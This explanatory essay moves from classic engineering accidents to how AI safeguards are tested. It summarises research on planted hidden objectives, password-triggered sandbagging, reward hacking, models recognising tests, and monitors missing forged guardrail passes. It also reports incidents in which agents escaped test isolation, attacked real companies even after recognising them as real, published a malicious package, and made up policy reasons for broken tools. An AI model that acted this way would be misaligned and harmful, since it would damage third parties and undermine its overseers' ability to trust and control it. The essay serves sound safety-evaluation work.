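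A second overdose at Yakima, in January 1987, came from a different fault. Each time the software repeated its set-up routine, it added one to a counter that went back to zero after 255. Whenever the counter was at zero, the software skipped its check of the turntable's position. An operator who pressed the button at a random moment would do so during a skipped check about one time in 256. Someone who tested the check twenty times would have had a 92% chance of seeing it work every time, and would have needed about 770 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

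Reports of the overdoses were also slow to spread. In February 1986, AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the Hamilton overdose. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

### A flight path the software had never flown

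The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The software failed on a kind of flight path that Ariane 4 had never flown, so Ariane 4's clean record had not tested it under those conditions.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the part of the software that failed wasn't needed after lift-off on Ariane 5. Engineers had added it to earlier Ariane rockets so they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, and had used it once, in 1989. The Board presumes that they kept it because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise.

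The engineers had identified seven variables that might become too large for the software to convert, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these variables either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the variable that caused the failure. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against flight-path data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

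The investigators describe a test that would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. They wouldn't have had to plant a fault, because a normal flight was enough to make the software fail.

Injecting the usual kind of fault might have given false reassurance. The designers were mainly concerned with random hardware failures, which a backup handles well. If a tester had switched off one navigation unit, the other would probably have taken over. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so they failed at almost the same time.

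The Ariane 5 project simulated complete flights, including equipment failures, but used software models instead of the real navigation units. It had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

### Damaged seals that held

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. All seven people on board were killed. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings or leaked past them.

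In this case all five steps had taken place. The seals had partly failed on earlier flights, and engineers had noticed and recorded the damage. The record looked clean only if one counted lost shuttles and ignored damaged seals. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, Feynman describes how officials took the success of those flights as evidence that flying with eroded seals was safe.

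Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was happening that they didn't understand. Without knowing what had limited the damage on earlier flights, they couldn't be confident that it would stay limited on the next. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second.

NASA officials also cited an experiment with planted faults, in which an O-ring failed only when it was cut one full radius deep. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of the radius, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". But the experiment measured how much damage a ring could survive and couldn't be used to predict how much the next flight would cause. Feynman points out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor.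 NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were about twice the predicted values.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. If the engineers' figure was right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record barely supported the managers' figure over the engineers'. By the rule of three, it showed only that the risk was probably below about 12%.

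Other rockets gave a better estimate of the failure rate because they had failed more often. A safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be reasonable for mature designs, and special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA's standard shifted. When engineers found unexpected damage, they analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. Similar damage on a later flight then fell within the accepted range, and slightly worse damage was only a small step beyond it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and nobody had to decide to take one large risk.

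Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, got used to pressing a key to continue after malfunctions. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In Tyler, Texas, the operator pressed the key after the first patient there was overdosed, and the patient felt a second shock.

A better test of the seals would have been to fire a full-size joint in cold weather, with rings already cut to various depths and holes in the putty that shielded them. The launch morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber seals more slowly. This proposed test is also an inference. Feynman himself emphasized understanding why the rings eroded before relying on them again.

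### Low injury rates at a refinery

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). A distillation tower had flooded with hydrocarbons during a restart, which sent liquid out of a vent stack like a geyser, according to the CSB's web page *Accident*. All 15 of the dead were in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum that released the liquid and vapour.

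CSB chairman Carolyn Merritt told reporters that BP measured its safety record by the number of injuries to individuals (*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Oil & Gas Journal). Most such injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Handrails and speed limits reduce them but don't stop a tower from overflowing. BP treated the injury rate, which measured failures of controls like these, as evidence about the separate controls that prevent overflows.

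The refinery's record wasn't clean, since it had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. Yet the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, did only one planned inspection of its process safety, in 1998. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the CSB criticized OSHA for focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The low injury rate that reassured BP could therefore also keep inspectors away. BP had other information too, but Claims Journal (2007) quotes Merritt as saying that executives and the board either didn't get process safety audits or failed to respond to them.

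A low injury rate might still be some evidence of good explosion controls, because a careful company may be careful about everything. But suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of refineries with good explosion controls have low injury rates, as do 40% of those with bad ones. A low rate then favours good controls by only 1.5 to 1. If managers' bonuses depend on the injury rate, a low rate is probably even weaker evidence, because managers can lower it by preventing falls.

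A planted test would have been fairly simple. Before the restart, someone could have sent a false high reading to the tower's level alarms and checked that they sounded and that the operators stopped the flow. This is an inference from how the tower flooded, much as the tank at Buncefield did later that year. Merritt advised the industry to get better at measuring risks to its facilities. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* quotes a CSB review that lists the tracking of safety performance indicators among the advances since the accident. Small leaks and failed alarm tests make good indicators because they happen often enough to count.

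### Selection and hindsight

Any system's first serious accident follows a record without one, so investigators are bound to keep finding clean records. Suppose that 1,000 plants have clean records and ten of them have broken controls. Over the next decade, half of those ten have an accident, and investigators find a clean record and a broken control at all five. If 500 plants had broken controls and half of them had an accident, investigators would find the same thing at all 250. Someone reading the reports couldn't tell whether 1% or 50% of the clean records were misleading without comparing the number of accidents with the number of plants.

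Feynman guarded against this kind of selection by also investigating the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. He found that officials had relaxed the standards there too. NASA first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the permitted time. Turbine blades then began to crack, which counts as a failure under the aviation regulator's rules. The limit for the blades became 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

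This finding shows that the problem wasn't confined to the boosters. But relaxed standards don't always lead to an accident. No shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure, though NASA later improved the engines.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, because an investigator already knows which problem caused the accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quotes Feynman as saying there had been "warning after warning after warning". But engineers who have a hundred unexplained problems on file don't know which one will destroy a shuttle.

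The Therac-25 fault was hard to find even for people who were looking for it. After the first overdose in Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the error. Borger knew what had gone wrong in Tyler but still needed two months to find the same fault in his Therac-20. The Ariane Board likewise says that design errors of this type are not easy to detect.

Readers can allow for hindsight by giving more weight to checks that somebody proposed before the accident. Ariane's engineers had planned to use the real navigation units in their simulated flights. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the Therac-25's turntable. Sixteen months later, the turntable was in the wrong position during the second Yakima overdose. The tests suggested here for the O-rings and for Texas City deserve less weight, because it is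 easy to design a test once the fault is known.

After Challenger, the shuttle flew 110 more times, with one loss, Columbia in 2003. That rate is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of any loss in those flights would have been about 1 in 900. The comparison is imperfect because NASA had redesigned the booster joints before those flights and a different fault destroyed Columbia.

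Measuring how often clean records are misleading requires testing controls whether or not they have been involved in an accident. CPSC inspectors did this with smoke alarms, and Savannah River mechanics did it with relief valves. The failure rates they found differ too much to suggest a typical figure, and neither is much help in estimating the rate for radiation machines or rockets.

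## Planted misbehaviour in tests of AI safeguards

Developers of AI models rely on several kinds of safety control. A classifier sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and forbidden ones. A monitor tracks what an AI agent does and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. In an audit, investigators examine the model itself, usually before release, for flaws its developers didn't intend. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so testers plant it, and what they plant determines which part of the control they test.

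| What testers plant | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to have a hidden flaw | Whether auditors can find a flaw without knowing what it is | Whether flaws that arise by accident are as easy to find |
| A model told to misbehave | Whether the monitor catches misbehaviour as it happens, and whether anything then stops it | Misbehaviour that nobody thought to ask for |
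| A prepared transcript placed among ordinary ones | Whether the monitor or a human reviewer recognises misbehaviour | Whether live transcripts reach the monitor |
| A fixed set of known bad inputs | Whether a classifier, or the model's own refusals, still work on them | New kinds of bad input |
| A faulty tool response | Whether an agent notices bad data | Harm that the agent does when its tools work |

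A monitor could catch the misbehaviour in every prepared transcript and still not be connected to the live agent, just as the emergency stop button at Buncefield was not connected. Telling a model to misbehave in a sealed test environment would reveal the missing connection, because the forbidden action would go ahead.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, then had teams of people look for it without knowing what it was. The objective involved reward hacking, or getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. People can therefore find a hidden objective, but three successes out of four are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model,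 so the result doesn't show how they would do on others.

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which could run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta. One behaviour is flattering every user. Another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

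The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

Some tools made the investigator worse. It succeeded only 30.9% of the time when given summaries of suspicious behaviour from Petri, a program that automatically runs test conversations with a model. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to check the behaviour Petri had flagged.

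All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models in an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless.

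A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. These two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. The red team gave the other three harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to see whether these would mislead the auditors.

The auditors, another three or four people, first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that sandbagged and wrongly accusing all three that didn't. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Someone tossing a coin would get two or fewer right half the time, so this is weak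 evidence that the auditors were worse than chance, but it does show that they couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

The auditors had done better in a practice round, when the red team made only a token effort. Their methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagging model. As with covert tests at airports, the detection rate depends on how hard the testers try to beat the control.

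Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could use this method without finding out whether the model was holding back.

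### Whether trained-in flaws resemble natural ones

Like planted software defects, the flaws planted in these exercises may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the flaw was planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22% on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. On the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

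Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the flaws of future models. They suspect the flaws they planted may be too easy to find. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that training on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during general training may be more spread out.

Taylor and colleagues give reasons why their results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Their red team deliberately trained models to fool auditors, which may make sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also write out its plan where a monitor could read it. But such a model might resist attempts to restore its performance, so training on one correct answer, which worked in their test, may not work on it.

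Software testers can restore old bugs to check whether their planted ones are realistic. The equivalent for audits would be to keep versions of models whose flaws arose by accident and give them to auditors who don't know what the flaws are. As with old bugs, there would be few such models.

### Faulty tools and forged approvals

An AI agent acts on what its tools return, so it needs to notice when a tool has failed. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests this by recording a clean run of a task, then repeating the task with one tool response replaced by a faulty one and the rest unchanged. If the agent fails, the developer can add a fix and run the agent again with the same fault.

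Five agent set-ups each attempted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The best set-up passed 105 and the worst 77. On average, agents passed 92% of scenarios in which the tool failed, for example by timing out, and 92% of those in which the tool's response or description contained an attack. They passed only 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data without an error message.

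In one scenario, the task was to find the current population of India, and the planted response gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three set-ups reported this figure as current, although the planted response included the year. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

The fixes worked for some faults but not others. For the weakest agent, retrying a failed request raised the pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but no fix raised its pass rate on out-of-date data above about four in ten. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, and they treat their finding about silent faults as a hypothesis.

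Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, planted only silent failures, in which twelve imitation business tools reported success but returned empty, garbled or incomplete data. Four older models gave 396 valid responses. They treated the bad result as real in 57% of these and admitted that something had gone wrong in 43%. The 57% includes some mild cases. One reply was counted as fabrication because it told the user that no profile data was available, which is a reasonable reading of an empty result.

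The remaining response, one of 396, blamed a restriction that didn't exist. Singh then added a standard instruction to protect privacy and data security, and 15 of 380 responses gave a made-up privacy or policy reason for the failure. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. The increase is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there was only one case without the instruction. An operator who reads such a reply in the records will think a safeguard worked, when in fact a tool is broken.

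In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could identify faults like these from an agent system's logs. They planted ten kinds of fault in five applications, each made up of several cooperating agents, and removed any sign of the planting from the logs. They then gave five AI models the 250 faulty logs and 25 clean ones. The best model named the right fault as its first choice in 24.8% of the faulty logs, compared with 9% for guessing. Naming the fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a monitor that only had to raise an alarm would probably do better.

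The models did worst at identifying a bypassed guardrail. A guardrail is a check that should block forbidden requests. The testers overrode its decision, so that a forbidden request went through and the log recorded a pass. No model included this fault in its top three guesses for more than one of the 25 logs, and the usual answer was that there was no fault. Showing the models a clean log of the same task didn't help, because a forged pass looks the same as a real one in the log.

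Reading the log more carefully won't solve this unless the reader has another way of knowing that the request was forbidden. A tester who sends a request they know is forbidden only has to check whether it goes through.

### When a model recognises the test

A passed test is good evidence only if the model would behave the same way in real use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that it may also behave worse if it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

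Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three companies' model families they compared.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that questioning a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test when it answered. Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and that outsiders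 often see only part of the reasoning.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used both methods at the UK AI Security Institute to look for sabotage by GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, on tasks that it could quietly do badly, such as preparing data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. Another AI model played the users and the tools.

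The researchers found no sabotage. A grading model flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks openly, which left them no chance to sabotage those tasks covertly.

A model might suspect a test because the environment looks fake or because the task is unusual. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks from the Institute's work in the simulation. When they showed the models simulated and real records side by side, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The environment was therefore fairly convincing, but the sabotage tasks still stood out from real work, largely because they were more sensitive.

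When the models could reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the task might be a test in 36% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model that raised the possibility often went on to treat the task as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers couldn't see its full reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't consider the possibility.

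Evidence conflicts on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* reports that when Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its mentions of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sheshadri and others that compared how often 25 models complied with requests in different contexts and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, which found that a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on what it did.

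The effect on a passed test can be large even if only some models behave this way. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. After *n* independent tests without misbehaviour, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks the situation is real:

*3 / (n(1 − r))*

With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1% if the model recognises none of them, 10% if it recognises 90%, and 100% if it recognises 99%, in which case the tests provide no evidence. More tests help only if the model fails to recognise some of them. If every scenario contains the same giveaway, a model that has learned to spot it will pass them all.

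Evaluators seldom know *r*. Searching for mentions of a test may underestimate it, and asking the model directly may overestimate it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught. Such a model could pass their tests without being sure they were tests.

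### Tests built from real usage

Testers can avoid many of these giveaways by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations between users and an earlier model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and grading models check it for misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

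The simulated conversations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, was correct 54% of the time on the same kinds, little better than chance. Such a set is still useful for checking whether a new model repeats old failures.

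Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because rare kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay rare. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

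The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can reduce.

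Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody planted it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. This is some evidence that audits can find natural flaws, but it comes from only one fairly common flaw.

OpenAI tested its own method on its own data, but it fixed its GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. A more serious limitation is that the same grading models measured both the forecast and the outcome. If they couldn't detect some kind of misbehaviour, it would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

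Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they could base forecasts on public ones. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. Using conversations from another company's model may also distort measurements of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seemed depended on which model wrote it, even after they had replaced the last few messages.

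Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. A third model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have that material, the third model chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

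Real usage contains few examples of the rarest dangers. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers could include more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. But if a new model can do things that its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations may contain no opportunity for it to misuse those abilities. Testers then have to invent the situation, as Souly and colleagues did, and the model may find it suspicious because nothing like it happens in ordinary use.

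## What deployment records show about AI safeguards

Developers have a record of how their models behave in real use, and reviewers sometimes rely on it when tests leave them unsure. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed in March that the risk of the model's misbehaviour leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

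METR had doubts about relying on the tests alone, because it expected the model to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests and knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of METR's own programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs.

METR also relied partly on an absence of reports when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

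Anthropic's sabotage report also cited a staff survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after someone followed up. METR couldn't tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

### What weeks of public use can rule out

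A few weeks of use without a known disaster are good evidence against failures that are both common and easy to see. Suppose, for illustration, that people had 100 million conversations with a model in that time. If the model caused a disaster once in a million conversations, and every disaster made the news, there would have been about 100 reports, so a clean record rules out that rate. If it caused a disaster only once in a billion conversations, there would have been about a 90% chance of seeing none.

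Failures that seldom become public are harder to rule out. If only one harmful act in 1,000 makes the news, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 harmful acts in those weeks.

Public use is especially weak evidence about sabotage. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, so the harm may not be visible for a long time. According to METR, the company considered eight ways this could happen. Most require access inside an AI company or a government. They include deliberately doing safety research badly, hiding weaknesses in code for future models to exploit, and corrupting those models' training data. Ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or cover letters, rarely give a model a chance to do these things.

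The weeks of public use therefore make it unlikely that Opus 4.6 often misbehaves in obvious ways, but they provide little evidence about patient, careful sabotage. METR became only somewhat more confident because of them, which seems reasonable.

Anthropic could learn more from its own staff's use of the model, but METR's review reports that the company's monitoring of Claude Code, a coding agent, has only 10% coverage. If that 10% is a random sample, it has a 10% chance of including something the agent does once, and a 65% chance of including at least one instance of something the agent does ten times. The agent would have to do it 29 times for the chance of detection to reach 95%, even if the monitor recognised every case in the sample. METR recommended raising the coverage to nearly 100% and red-teaming the monitoring, which means having people try to get misbehaviour past it.

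### Six runs out of 141,006

A company's records can also contain failures it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results.

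The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. In fact, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environments, the internet was available. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations:

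- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it carried on.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from there to get further into that company's systems.
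- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

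In this case, the chain from a demand to a recorded incident broke at the fourth step. The control, isolation of the test environment, was missing when the models tried to get out. Real systems suffered visible effects and the transcripts recorded what the models had done, but nobody noticed for about three months. The registry's security systems removed the package automatically, so at least one outside control worked, but the removal did not lead anybody back to the test.

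Until 23 July, Anthropic could have reported no known incidents in 141,006 runs. The rule of three would have put the incident rate below 2.1 per 100,000 runs, with 95% confidence. The review found a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, about twice that limit.

Even the six runs don't show how often the isolation was missing, because a model that had an open connection but solved the exercise without using it would not have produced an incident. Anthropic and Irregular also carried out the review themselves, although Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

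Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. It had switched those safeguards off for the tests to measure what the models could do without them, so the incidents don't show how well the safeguards work.

### Reading transcripts or testing the connection

How likely was a routine spot check to find one of the six runs? Someone who picks 1,000 of the 141,006 at random leaves out any particular run with probability 1 − 1,000/141,006, or 99.3%. The chance of including at least one of the six is therefore about:

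*1 − 0.993⁶ = 4%*

For a 95% chance, the reader needs a fraction *f* of the transcripts that satisfies (1 − *f*)⁶ = 0.05. This gives *f* = 39%, or about 55,000 transcripts. (The rule of three would suggest about 70,000, but it doesn't allow for the fact that nobody reads the same transcript twice.)

These figures assume that the reader recognises every incident. A reader who overlooks half of them would need to read about 111,000 transcripts. Finding all three incidents is harder, since two of them occurred in only one run each. Even a perfect reader would need to read about 137,000 transcripts, nearly all of them, to have a 95% chance of finding all three.

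Anthropic found them in two days, so it presumably used software to search for signs of internet access. A targeted search is much faster than reading at random, but someone has to know what to search for. Anthropic looked for internet access because OpenAI had just reported a similar problem.

A connection test could have found the fault before any model ran. A tester tries to reach an outside address that should be unreachable from inside each environment, and if the attempt succeeds, the isolation has failed. One attempt per environment is enough to find an ordinary open connection, because the connection is open whether or not a model uses it. If there were 500 environments, for example, the tester would make 500 attempts instead of reading 55,000 transcripts. Anthropic says that checking all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

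It would be better to repeat the check at the start of every run, because someone could change the settings after the first one. At one second per attempt, 141,006 attempts would take about 39 hours of computer time. The tester should also run the same program on a machine that does have internet access, because a broken program might report "no connection" everywhere, which would look the same as perfect isolation.

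A connection test can miss some failures. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so a simple attempt to connect would probably have failed and the environment would have passed the test. The test also checks only the isolation, not how a model behaves when it is allowed online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the Institute had deliberately given it access.

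Anthropic seems to have become more critical of its models' part in the incidents. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In a later assessment, it said its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added planted tests, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise with no legitimate solution. This fault is realistic, like a restored software bug, but a model that passes the test could still misbehave in a situation nobody has encountered yet.

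### Monitors on real traffic

OpenAI had monitors that could raise an alarm when its agents misbehaved, but they were off during the internal cybersecurity tests in which the Hugging Face incident began. This comes from Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the company's October description of its monitoring. Anyone counting alerts also needs to know which activity the monitors covered, because a lack of alerts could mean the monitors were off.

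OpenAI has since extended the coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, it now monitors every evaluation, every setting in which the model uses tools, and every run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scores. It also monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the system as it stood in July. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

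OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident to see whether its new monitors would have caught it. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The recording is a useful test because the misbehaviour is real. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after this incident, so catching it again is only weak evidence that the monitors would catch other kinds of misbehaviour. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

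A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model got onto the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which computers use to look up addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody planted this fault, and the monitoring and human review both worked, but a detection rate can't be estimated from one success.

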